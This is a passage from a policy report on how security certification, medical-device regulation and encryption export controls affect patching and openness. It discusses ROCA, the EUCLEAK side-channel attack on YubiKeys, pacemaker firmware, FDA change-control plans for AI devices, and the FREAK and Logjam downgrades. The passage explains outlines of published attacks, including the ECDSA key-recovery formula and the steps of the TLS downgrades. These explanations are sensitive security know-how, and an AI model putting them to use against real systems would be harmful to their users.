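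Devices certified at EAL5+ had contained the flaw since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues found it by statistically analyzing many keys they had exported from cards, without reverse engineering the chip or its library, so secrecy did not stop them. A cryptographer reading the source code might have questioned the formula sooner, though evaluators with confidential access to the product evidently did not stop it.

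In Estonia, the flaw affected about 800,000 identity cards, which more than half the population held and used to sign documents and vote online. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November 2017, and five weeks later owners had updated about 330,000 cards, many of them from home, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), from the state's Information System Authority (RIA). RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* states that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had misused a card through the flaw.

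Estonia could have learned of the problem earlier. A memo to EU members on 20 June 2017 named two affected certified products, which another company had built on Infineon's chips, but it did not mention Infineon. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same library. *sec-certs* followed the references in public certificates from the two named products and found that they did not lead to the Estonian card. An expert had to realize that the library version, 1.02.013, was the relevant detail and search for it. According to *sec-certs*, the Estonian government received the information only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

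### EUCLEAK: a timing leak that lasted 14 years

A side channel is a physical effect, such as power use or electromagnetic radiation, that reveals information about a calculation. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) used one to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a login device that contains an Infineon chip.

The device signs with ECDSA. For each signature it picks a fresh secret number *k*, which must never become known. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and the attacker also knows *h*, the hash of the signed message. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key *d*:

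*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

where *N* is a public constant. To produce *s*, the chip has to find the inverse of *k*, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *N*. Infineon's library did this through a chain of divisions, and the time each one took depended on the numbers involved. A probe near the chip could pick up the differences. The library did disguise *k* by multiplying it by a random number. However, that number was only 32 bits long, as Roche notes in conference slides, so a computer can try all four billion or so possibilities.

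Working this out took two years. A YubiKey never reveals its private keys, so Roche could not check guesses on it. Roche bought a cheap programmable card with a similar Infineon chip and loaded it with known keys. That card could also verify signatures, which made it easier to see how the library worked, because verification involves no secret and so needs less protection.

The finished attack takes a few minutes of measurements on an opened device and about a day of computing. Roche expects that more engineering could cut the computing time to under an hour. The basic equipment costs about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 but thinks a cheaper one would do. The thief may also need the victim's password. Roche advises people to keep using the devices, since remote phishing is a much more common danger.

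The flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips and the vulnerable part of the library had gone through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 and nearly 30 reviews of smaller changes. Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a tested patch. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already moved to another library in May.

On ENISA's table, the attack would probably score too low for the chip to meet AVA_VAN.5. The total is 28, assuming more than four months to devise the attack, under a week to repeat it, an expert with specialized equipment in both phases, and two points for practising on a related card. Raters might add points if they thought the attack needed experts in several fields. Still, the attack required no confidential document, so the chip's reputation evidently depended on nobody having found the leak.

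### What the certificate archive can show

*sec-certs* tried to match 5,356 certificates with entries in the US government's vulnerability database to see how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. It found known vulnerabilities for 362 products, a lower bound because many certificates could not be matched. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The rest were already public, although some vendors may have patched them before certification.

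Higher assurance levels were associated with less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28), but had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities. This is modest evidence in favour of demanding evaluations, but the study excluded smart cards because the vulnerability database held only two distinct flaws for the whole category. These were ROCA and a flaw in a chip from the Dutch company NXP, which together affected 23 certificates. The smart-card industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so an outsider can't tell whether the list is short because the chips are secure or because flaws go unreported.

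Unpublished evidence also makes repairs hard to track. *sec-certs* examined 25 approved updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. In several others, a flaw was dismissed as outside the evaluation's boundary, with the reasons given in an unpublished report.

The published part of an evaluation is more useful to outside researchers. Roche learned which chip and library version the YubiKey contained from a security target on a French government website. Researchers studying Minerva, another timing flaw in ECDSA, traced it to a certified library whose security target described fast functions without side-channel protection, which the card had apparently used by mistake. They would all have had much less to work with if the chips had been secret and uncertified.

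Such documents also help show how far a flaw spreads. Janovsky and colleagues found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on a single Infineon chip with the ROCA library. The version lock slows the repair of each of these products.

### The case for a secret design

Chip makers have better reasons for secrecy than most software companies. An attacker can cut into a chip and aim a laser at it, and a drawing of the circuits shows where to aim. A remote update can replace faulty software, as it did in Estonia, but it cannot change a circuit. Roche's two years of work are evidence that secrecy makes attacks harder. Independent experts can still review a secret design, because the maker can show a laboratory everything without losing points.

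Keeping the design secret mostly affects the first attack. According to ENISA's guidance, the exploitation phase does not usually require sensitive or critical information, since the first attacker can pass on instructions. Once somebody sells or publishes those instructions, the secrecy no longer slows attackers down, but physical barriers such as the need for expensive equipment still do. This is a good argument for scoring secrecy separately, so that buyers can see how much of a chip's rating would remain after a leak.

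Opponents of secret designs appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) observes that hardware designers commonly use obfuscation as a core defence instead. It cites the SIMPLE-Crypto Association, which develops open cryptographic hardware and argues that openness allows a better evaluation of the worst case. But open code does not guarantee that someone will find a leak; OpenSSL's timing flaw in ECDSA was in public code.

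Infineon and its competitors would probably keep their designs secret even without the six points, so the rule matters mainly to a company that wants to publish its designs.

### OpenTitan, an open chip without a certificate

Commercial security chips can have a public design. Google and its partners have spent seven years developing OpenTitan, an open-source design for a chip that checks that a computer runs only authorized software. Nuvoton makes the first version. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that the company expected to use it in its data centres later that year.

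It is still unclear whether such a chip can get a top rating. OpenTitan does not appear to have a Common Criteria certificate as of December 2026, but the project may not have finished the work. According to its roadmap, *Looking ahead*, the project has scheduled new cryptographic hardware with the resistance to side channels and induced faults that certification requires, and expects it to be mature in 2027. There is no public sign that a laboratory has refused OpenTitan a certificate or marked it down for being open.

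*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked both engineering samples and production chips with lasers, electromagnetic probes and other tools. The published summary includes no attack scores or specific weaknesses. But OpenTitan's test catalogue is open, so another laboratory can repeat published measurements. Outsiders could not do this for certified products, according to *sec-certs*. Fraunhofer worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that runs OpenTitan, so it would be useful for a laboratory with no ties to them to repeat the work.

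Outsiders still face obstacles. lowRISC notes that Nuvoton's chips are not for sale on the open market, although a researcher could take one out of a Chromebook. A chip also has no equivalent of a file hash, so someone who has read the design cannot easily show that the silicon matches it. Even here, documentation for Common Criteria certification is among the materials reserved for paying members, according to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable*. This restriction appears to be a way of funding the project, since the scoring rules do not require it.

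Certifying an OpenTitan chip at AVA_VAN.5 would be the best available test of the credit given for secrecy. It would show that a maker can give up the points for a confidential design and still earn enough through physical protection to pass.

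## Medical devices in the United States and the European Union

Regulators have more reason to control changes to medical devices than to cryptographic libraries, because a bad update can stop an implanted pacemaker from working. US rules still leave device makers more room to patch than FIPS 140 does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said for years that most security fixes need no new review, but many manufacturers and hospitals have acted as if review were required.

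### How a device reaches the US market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many of the simplest are exempt from review before sale, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. Most of the others go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA then "clears" the device. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices, including pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

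According to an FDA fact sheet on cybersecurity, the agency does not test devices before they go on sale. It reviews the results of tests that the manufacturer has run or paid for. It publishes a summary of each decision but keeps trade secrets confidential, normally including the source code. The evidence is therefore closed, as in Common Criteria evaluations, but no outside laboratory has to attack the product first.

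The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. For a device with premarket approval, it files a supplement to the original application. The manufacturer decides whether a change requires a submission, and must document the change either way. The maker of a glucose meter would probably need a new clearance to rewrite the formula that turns a sensor reading into a blood sugar level, but probably not to replace a vulnerable networking library. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, a module's certificate no longer covers it after even a one-line fix.

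### Does approval stop manufacturers from patching?

The FDA says in a fact sheet that manufacturers "can always update" a medical device for security, and lists the belief that they cannot among the "myths" it corrects. The agency typically does not need to review a change made solely to strengthen security. Hospitals may also patch devices, but the FDA advises them to work with the manufacturer, which remains responsible for validating software changes.

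Indiana University describes a belief among people who run regulated systems that patches involve "onerous changes requiring FDA approval and paperwork". It tells them that the FDA need not approve such patches, though internal validation may still be necessary. The FDA has repeated this correction, which suggests that not everyone believed it, and MedTech Intelligence's *Myth, fact* covered it for an industry audience. But ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* said that updates to medical devices need FDA approval first.

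According to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, most manufacturers still lagged in delivering security updates, even though the FDA considers these routine. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 523 recalls between 2002 and 2010 that were due to software. Of these, 428 mentioned a software upgrade, but only 13 listed it as available online. In most of the highest-risk recalls, the manufacturer sent someone to upgrade the device or had it shipped back. One of that paper's researchers reported a software vulnerability in a defibrillator to the FDA in July 2011, and the report took nine months to appear in the agency's database.

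This evidence shows that patching was slow and that people misunderstood the rule, but not that the misunderstanding caused the delay. A manufacturer that never contacts the FDA still has to check that its patch hasn't broken anything, and if the device has no secure way to receive updates, someone has to visit every hospital to install it. In the earlier model of a vendor's decision to repair a flaw, the FDA's policy removes most of the recertification cost *R* but leaves these other costs. The rule may also have been a convenient excuse, since a manufacturer that doesn't want to pay for a patch can tell a hospital that the regulator is preventing it, and few customers would know enough to argue.

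### The 2017 pacemaker update

The security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. MedSec worked with the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and made the claims public in August 2016. Abbott released new pacemaker firmware a year later.

CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws. The pacemakers checked radio commands using a key and a time stamp, but a nearby attacker could bypass the check and change the device's settings. They also accepted unlimited "wake-up" signals, so an attacker could run down the battery. The two older models sent patient information without encryption. CISA judged that an attack would take a high level of skill.

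The flaws affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, according to the American Hospital Association (2017), which knew of no patients harmed as a result. ITPro put the number abroad at 280,000. The FDA approved the firmware update on 23 August 2017, and CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* notes that the update counted as a recall, although no pacemakers had to be removed.

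In the best-known case, a security patch for an Abbott pacemaker did need FDA approval, probably because pacemakers are in the highest risk class and the patch changed which commands the device would accept. In its fact sheet, the FDA says only that such patches don't "typically" need review, but a manufacturer watching this case could easily have concluded that they generally do. The approval date does not show how much of the year the FDA spent on its review and how much Abbott spent on its own work.

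Once the patch was available, most of the delay came from patients and doctors. The update took about three minutes, but a health care provider had to install it in person. CISA passed on Abbott's warning that the update could erase the pacemaker's settings or disable the device completely. Abbott's medical advisers recommended that patients who depended on their pacemaker for every beat get the update where temporary pacing equipment was at hand.

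Some doctors thought the update was riskier than the flaw it fixed. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital in Connecticut said his hospital was not recommending the update. He put the chance of a patient's device being hacked at "one-in-a-billion" and worried about harming someone who had been doing fine. Other doctors avoided bringing the subject up. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* cites a study in which 25 percent of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The update was evidently safer than many had feared, but most patients left that visit with the flaw unfixed.

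In 2007, OpenSSL's users had to choose between a repaired module and a validated one. Abbott's patients no longer faced that choice once the FDA approved the repaired firmware, but most still did not get the update. Better evidence about the risks of updating would have helped them more than faster approval.

### Older devices in the European Union

In the EU, manufacturers vouch for most of the lowest-risk devices themselves, and organizations called notified bodies certify the rest. No central agency clears devices. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, replaced looser directives. Because there were too few notified bodies to recertify every product in time, Article 120 of the Regulation lets many devices that qualified under the old directives stay on sale for a transitional period.

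In 2023 the EU extended this transition period to 31 December 2027 for the riskiest devices, including most implants in the two highest risk classes, and to 31 December 2028 for the others. Manufacturers had to apply for certification under the new rules by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September that year. They must also not make significant changes to the device's design or intended purpose. A manufacturer that does so loses the transitional status and needs a full certificate under the Regulation before selling the changed version.

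Guidance from the EU's national authorities, known as MDCG 2020-3, treats bug fixes and security updates as insignificant changes in most cases. A new diagnostic feature is a significant change, and a change to an algorithm can be. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for irregular heartbeats and was certified under the old directive in 2019. The company can fix a security hole and keep selling the program. But if it develops a better detection algorithm, it may have to keep selling the old version until a notified body certifies the new one. The transitional rule therefore discourages improvements in accuracy more than it discourages security patches, though nobody appears to have counted how many improvements manufacturers have held back.

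This guidance covers only the older devices. Manufacturers manage changes to devices already certified under the Regulation through their quality systems and their notified body's oversight, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. These exchanges are private, so outsiders will find it hard to learn how a particular notified body judges changes. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision of the Regulation that would end the automatic five-year limit on certificates and let a manufacturer agree a plan for future changes with its notified body in advance, much as the FDA already allows.

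### Getting to look inside

Because the FDA does not test devices itself, outside researchers often provide the only independent test a device gets. In January 2025, CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reported that researchers had found a hidden function in the firmware of a patient monitor, a bedside device that displays vital signs. The function copied files from a remote computer onto the monitor, overwriting what was there. CISA considered whether this was a crude way to deliver updates, but unlike a manufacturer's normal update system, the function kept no record of which version was installed.

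Reading a medical device's firmware can mean breaking a digital lock, which US copyright law forbids even if the researcher never sells a copy. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and in 2014 a group of patients and researchers asked for one covering medical devices. The group included Hugo Campos, who wanted the data his implanted defibrillator was collecting about his heart, and Karen Sandler, a lawyer with the same kind of implant who had asked for its source code without success.

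The FDA raised safety concerns, but in 2015 the Librarian granted much of what the group had asked for. Patients could read the data their implants were already transmitting, and researchers could examine devices that would not be used on patients. Later rounds widened both exemptions, and the same process produced others for vehicle software. Device approval did not create these obstacles, which came from copyright law and the manufacturers' own locks, but it did not remove them either. *BAKE*, a study of security in biotechnology products, found that some experts wanted firmware to be open to its users, whereas the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to document their firmware but does not require them to publish it.

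A newer law gives at least the FDA some information about the software inside a device. Section 524B of the US statute on medical devices took effect on 29 March 2023, according to *Cybersecurity*, a page on the FDA's website. The section applies to new submissions for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, and must give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and other ready-made software components.

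A software bill of materials would have helped Estonia trace the ROCA flaw to its identity cards in 2017. A hospital with these lists for all its devices could search them for a vulnerable version of OpenSSL in minutes. The law requires the manufacturer to send the list to the FDA but does not make it public. FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers share it with users, and a hospital can make sharing it a condition of purchase. An independent researcher usually has to extract the firmware and identify the components herself, which is also the only way to check the manufacturer's list.

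### Loop, before and after clearance

People with type 1 diabetes and their relatives built Loop, an iPhone app, outside the approval system. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, predicts the user's blood sugar and adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Its developers published the source code, and users compile and install the app themselves. A user with enough skill can read the code, know that the same code is running on her phone, and test or change it, which few certified products of any kind allow.

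Early versions of Loop could control certain old Medtronic pumps only because of a weakness in the pumps' radio security. If Medtronic had been able to patch those pumps remotely, it would have made them safer and stopped Loop from controlling them. Users also risked harm from their own mistakes. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorized combinations of diabetes devices, after one such system gave a patient too much insulin.

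Tidepool, a non-profit software developer, set out to turn Loop into a regulated product. It supported its application with data from people who were already using the home-built app, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023.

Clearance did not require Tidepool to close the source code, and Tidepool has continued to publish code for the project. But it changed who controls the version that runs, because it covers only the app that Tidepool builds and maintains under its own quality system, for patients with a prescription. Anyone who changes the code and compiles it is using a home-built version of Loop, which is not cleared. Users also have a harder time checking that the app matches the published source. Apple encrypts the apps it distributes through its store, so users cannot simply build Tidepool's source and compare hashes, and must rely on Tidepool's assurance that the two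 match.

Most patients probably gain from this exchange, because they could never have audited the code and they get a company that must investigate complaints and report injuries. Patients who want to check everything can still build the original. The arrangement works because the FDA cleared the new product without forcing the old one off the internet, as a stricter regulator might have done.

### Approving changes in advance

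AI devices fit badly into a system designed for products that stay the same. Developers can often improve them by retraining on new data, but a retrained model may give different answers for any patient. *AEGIS* reports that by June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and that manufacturers generally lock the model after authorization.

A predetermined change control plan loosens this version lock. The manufacturer describes planned changes, and the FDA reviews the description along with the device. If the manufacturer later makes one of those changes and the new version passes the agreed tests, it can release the update without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a modification protocol,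 and an assessment of benefits and risks. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand.

The guidance illustrates the limits with an imaginary program that helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its plan allows new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the program performs as well on them as before. The manufacturer can therefore add two phones without asking the FDA. It would need a new submission to use heat-sensing cameras, or to offer the program directly to patients, because neither is in the plan. If a manufacturer releases a significant change outside its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and selling it is illegal.

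Fibresolve, a real diagnostic model, shows how this works in practice. It examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from some 200 related diseases. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) accepted a plan that allows its developer, Imvaria, to make three kinds of change:

- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs, such as age or the results of breathing tests, alongside the scan

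Imvaria used the plan to build version 2. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company added a second network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1. The researchers, some of whom work for Imvaria, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, including 83 with the disease.

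The new version had to pass a non-inferiority test, which it would fail if it could plausibly be worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 10 percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model rules out.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Lowest change allowed |
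|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | −10 |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | −10 |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. It found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the update did no harm and may have helped a little.

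The choice of comparison matters more with later updates. The FDA's public summary says that Imvaria will compare each new version with "the prior version". Under that rule alone, three updates that each lower sensitivity by 3 points might all pass, leaving the model 9 points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed. An example in the FDA's guidance avoids this by always comparing with the original device. Fibresolve has a different safeguard, which is that every version must also meet the original's fixed targets of sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. The company can also learn the quirks of a test set if it keeps reusing the same 300 patients. Their records date from 2005 to 2018, so they are weak evidence of how well the model works on patients today.

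### How many plans there are, and who can read them

Few manufacturers have used the new route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4 percent. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7 percent. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 22 radiology devices with plans that the FDA cleared in 2025. These two counts total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, so the studies must differ in what they count as an AI device or a plan. *April 2026* (2026), a monthly review by the consultancy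 Innolitics, found three plans among 27 newly authorized devices.

The plans are not public, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance a new version must achieve, leaving out trade secrets. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that about 72 percent of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined had public information on all four elements they looked for. The radiology preprint used a stricter eight-point test, on which the summaries averaged 5 and some scored 0. None of the summaries gave a threshold at which falling performance would trigger retraining. For nine of 34 devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand.

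Fibresolve's summary is fairly informative by these standards, but it gives no numbers. It requires a new version to be "non-inferior" without stating the margin. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reported a 10-point margin when they published their results in July 2026, but version 2 already existed by then. The plan's date is also unclear, because Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the FDA authorized it with the original device, while the FDA's summary describes it as an addition to that device. The architecture and training procedure remain proprietary, and the software runs in the cloud, so a hospital must rely on Imvaria's reports to know which version analyzed a scan.

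A change plan makes a device easier to improve but can also make it harder to check. Under the old rules, a significant change to the model usually led to a new submission and a new public summary. With a plan, one summary may cover several versions, and a researcher who tested the first may not know whether the results apply to later ones. The FDA recommends that manufacturers update the labelling with each change and describe the device's current performance, which would solve much of this problem if they all did it thoroughly.

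According to the radiology preprint, the FDA should make standardized public reporting a condition of authorizing a plan. The case for secrecy is weak, at least for pass marks. Knowing that Fibresolve's sensitivity must not fall by more than 10 points tells a competitor nothing about its network, but a hospital could use that number to decide whether to accept the next update.

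## Export controls on encryption

The state sorts encryption products into classes and decides how freely each class may be exported. An export licence does not certify that a product is safe or well made, so a badly written program can receive one. This report includes export controls because a product's class affects its sales much as a certificate would, and developers redesigned their products to get into the favoured class. Some redesigns weakened the encryption, for example by shortening the key, which is a weakness anyone can see. Others caused a separate harm by making the encryption harder for outsiders to inspect or change.

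In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* explains that people abroad could use encryption to harm national security, foreign policy and law enforcement. Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* gives much the same reason. An intelligence agency that reads a foreign army's messages may lose that ability if the army buys good American software. Microsoft's *Government Regulation of Cryptography* (1996), a page of questions and answers for developers, objected that foreign companies and the internet already supplied strong encryption. People who looked for it could get it, but the controls could still affect the many who used whatever came with their computer.

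### Weak editions for export

In the 1990s, American companies could export ordinary encryption software fairly easily if its keys were short, generally 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which a computer testing a billion keys a second can try in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. Computers of the time were slower, but in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered a 40-bit key from a Netscape browser session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

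Companies responded by making two editions of their products. Microsoft sold a 128-bit version of Internet Explorer in the United States and a weaker one abroad, and complained that foreign customers were "not satisfied with 'crypto lite.'" In late 1996 the government offered temporary licences for 56-bit products to companies that committed to key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare copy of the key.

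Sometimes only a setting made the encryption weak. According to *CSP Signatures*, a technical note on Geoff Chappell's website, one Windows 95 file had all the code to make RSA keys of almost any size, but Microsoft limited it to 512 bits.

The export edition of Internet Explorer had weaker encryption than the domestic edition but was no harder to verify, because both were closed-source and a foreign buyer could easily find out the key length.

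### FREAK and Logjam

Browsers and web servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. To comply with United States export rules, early versions of TLS included weak "export-grade" methods with 512-bit public keys. Many operators left these methods switched on long after the United States had relaxed its limits, which seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer listed them.

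In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack by someone who can alter traffic between a browser and a server. When the browser requests ordinary RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a weak key it didn't request, but a bug in several TLS libraries, including OpenSSL and Apple's, made browsers accept it. Factoring such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result for days. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates supported export-grade RSA.

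Logjam followed two months later and attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The two sides use a public prime *p* and a public base *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, and the server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Both can then compute

*gᵃᵇ* mod *p*

and use the result to make their encryption keys. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, the browser sends 4, the server sends 10, and both arrive at 18. An eavesdropper has to work out which power of 5 gives 4. That is easy with a prime as small as 23 and infeasible with a large enough one.

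In the versions of TLS then in use, the server's signature covered its prime but not the name of the chosen method, so an attacker could ask the server for the export-grade method and tell the browser that the reply was an ordinary one. The browser received a short prime with a valid signature and continued the connection.

Most of the work of breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same few primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this work in advance for the most common 512-bit prime, which took about a week. They could then break individual connections in about a minute. Of the servers that supported the export mode, 80 percent used that prime. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. Adrian and colleagues also estimated that a government could break the most common 1,024-bit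 prime and read traffic to 18 percent of the sites in that million that used encryption, though the export rules did not cause that weakness.

No law required anyone to keep the export modes after the limits ended. Careless operators, software bugs and the gap in the signature all contributed, but without the export limits there would have been no 512-bit mode to fall back on. American users suffered too, although the rules were meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption. Secrecy played little part, since OpenSSL's source code was public throughout and anyone could test a server by requesting an export-grade connection, which is how researchers counted the vulnerable ones.

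### Microsoft's signature on every plug-in

A 40-bit limit achieves little if the buyer can replace the weak encryption with something stronger. The United States therefore also restricted the export of products that let buyers add their own encryption, even if the products were sold without strong encryption.

Microsoft designed an interface called CryptoAPI that let any application use Windows to encrypt data. Plug-ins called cryptographic service providers did the encryption, and other companies could write their own. Microsoft explained that unrestricted access to CryptoAPI would have made Windows itself ineligible for export. It therefore built Windows to load only plug-ins that carried Microsoft's digital signature.

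In *CryptoAPI & Export*, a message to a security mailing list, Microsoft employee Johnston (1996) confirmed that the requirement applied to every plug-in, including those that could only make digital signatures. Microsoft's signature meant that nobody had altered the plug-in and that it complied with export law where that law applied, but Microsoft was not vouching for the algorithm or the author.

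An American developer who planned to sell a plug-in only in the United States and Canada sent Microsoft a certificate promising this, then made an appointment to have the plug-in signed. A developer who wanted to export first needed government approval, which Microsoft checked independently. For foreign developers, Microsoft needed one export licence to send the development kit abroad, because the kit counted as a munition, and another to sign the resulting plug-in, because signing counted as a "defense service". Microsoft did not expect the government to approve many of these licences.

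A programmer in Norway could therefore read the source code of an encryption plug-in and compile it herself, but could not load it on her own copy of Windows. She could build the encryption directly into an application, but other Windows programs could not use it through the shared interface. Altering one of Microsoft's own plug-ins did not work either. *CSP Signatures* notes that longer keys in the Windows 95 file would have been "just a matter of patching", except that Windows would have refused to load the patched file. Someone with more skill could patch the part of Windows that checked signatures, so the requirement was a bigger obstacle to ordinary users and small developers than to a foreign intelligence service.

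Microsoft also had a security reason for the signature, and called protection against tampering its "primary purpose". But tamper protection doesn't explain why foreign developers needed an American licence, or why owners could not make Windows accept a signing key of their own. Microsoft said that export law shaped that part of the design.

Stevens (2008), in *Quickpost*, found that Windows still required the signature in January 2008, years after the United States had relaxed its limits on key length. Microsoft may have kept the requirement for security or out of habit. The export rules also gave Microsoft a reason to keep it, because BIS still puts products with an "open cryptographic interface" in a stricter class. Once a company has filed a classification request, it can export such a product to a list of favoured countries, but it generally needs a licence to export it elsewhere.

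### The mass-market note

Most phones and laptops contain strong encryption and cross borders without a licence. They can do so largely because of a note in the export lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. The lists cover products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, which includes nearly all modern encryption. The note then releases a product that meets four conditions, set out in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022):

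- shops or websites sell it to the public without restriction
- its "cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user"
- users can install it without substantial help from the supplier
- the exporter will give its government details on request

The second condition is also in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—"Information Security"*, revised in July 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, its members last agreed amendments in December 2025.

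Suppose two companies sell encrypted USB drives that use the same standard cipher. One locks the firmware, and the other lets owners replace the encryption code with their own. The locked drive qualifies as a mass-market product and can go to most countries without a licence, but the other does not qualify because its owners can change the encryption. Under the US rules, the maker of the unlocked drive would have to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a classification request with technical details, wait 30 days before shipping to many customers, and report most foreign sales twice a year. If BIS decided that the drive had an open cryptographic interface, the maker would need a licence for much of the world. The cheapest way for the maker to avoid these requirements would be to lock the firmware.

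The note does not define "easily", so a drive that only an expert could reprogram might still pass. A locked product can also have public source code. The condition still works as a modification ban, but it is milder than the bans in some radio rules because the second drive remains legal to make and sell.

Other provisions have a similar effect. BIS's *Mass market* explains that a component can qualify only if its features are fixed. The Wassenaar list separately exempts some smart cards, including those whose encryption nobody can reprogram for another use.

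The condition that users cannot easily change the encryption made more sense when exported encryption had to be weak, because users could otherwise have upgraded a product past the limit. After a change in the Wassenaar lists, a US rule (BIS, 2002) removed the ceiling on key length for mass-market products, subject to a 30-day review. BIS now says in an overview that there is "no 'unexportable' level of encryption" under its main licence exception. Governments have therefore given up most of the limit on strength but kept the condition. Officials may still want it because a classification means little if the customer can replace the function they classified.

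It is hard to say how many manufacturers have locked a product because of the note. Companies also lock firmware to prevent tampering, protect their designs or reduce support calls, and few have explained their reasons as plainly as Microsoft did for its plug-ins.

The US rules avoid the version lock that caused trouble under FIPS 140. A company needs a new classification if it changes the algorithms, but BIS exempts patches, new releases and updates to encryption components. OpenSSL's one-line fix in 2007 would not have needed a new review under these rules.

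### Printed source code

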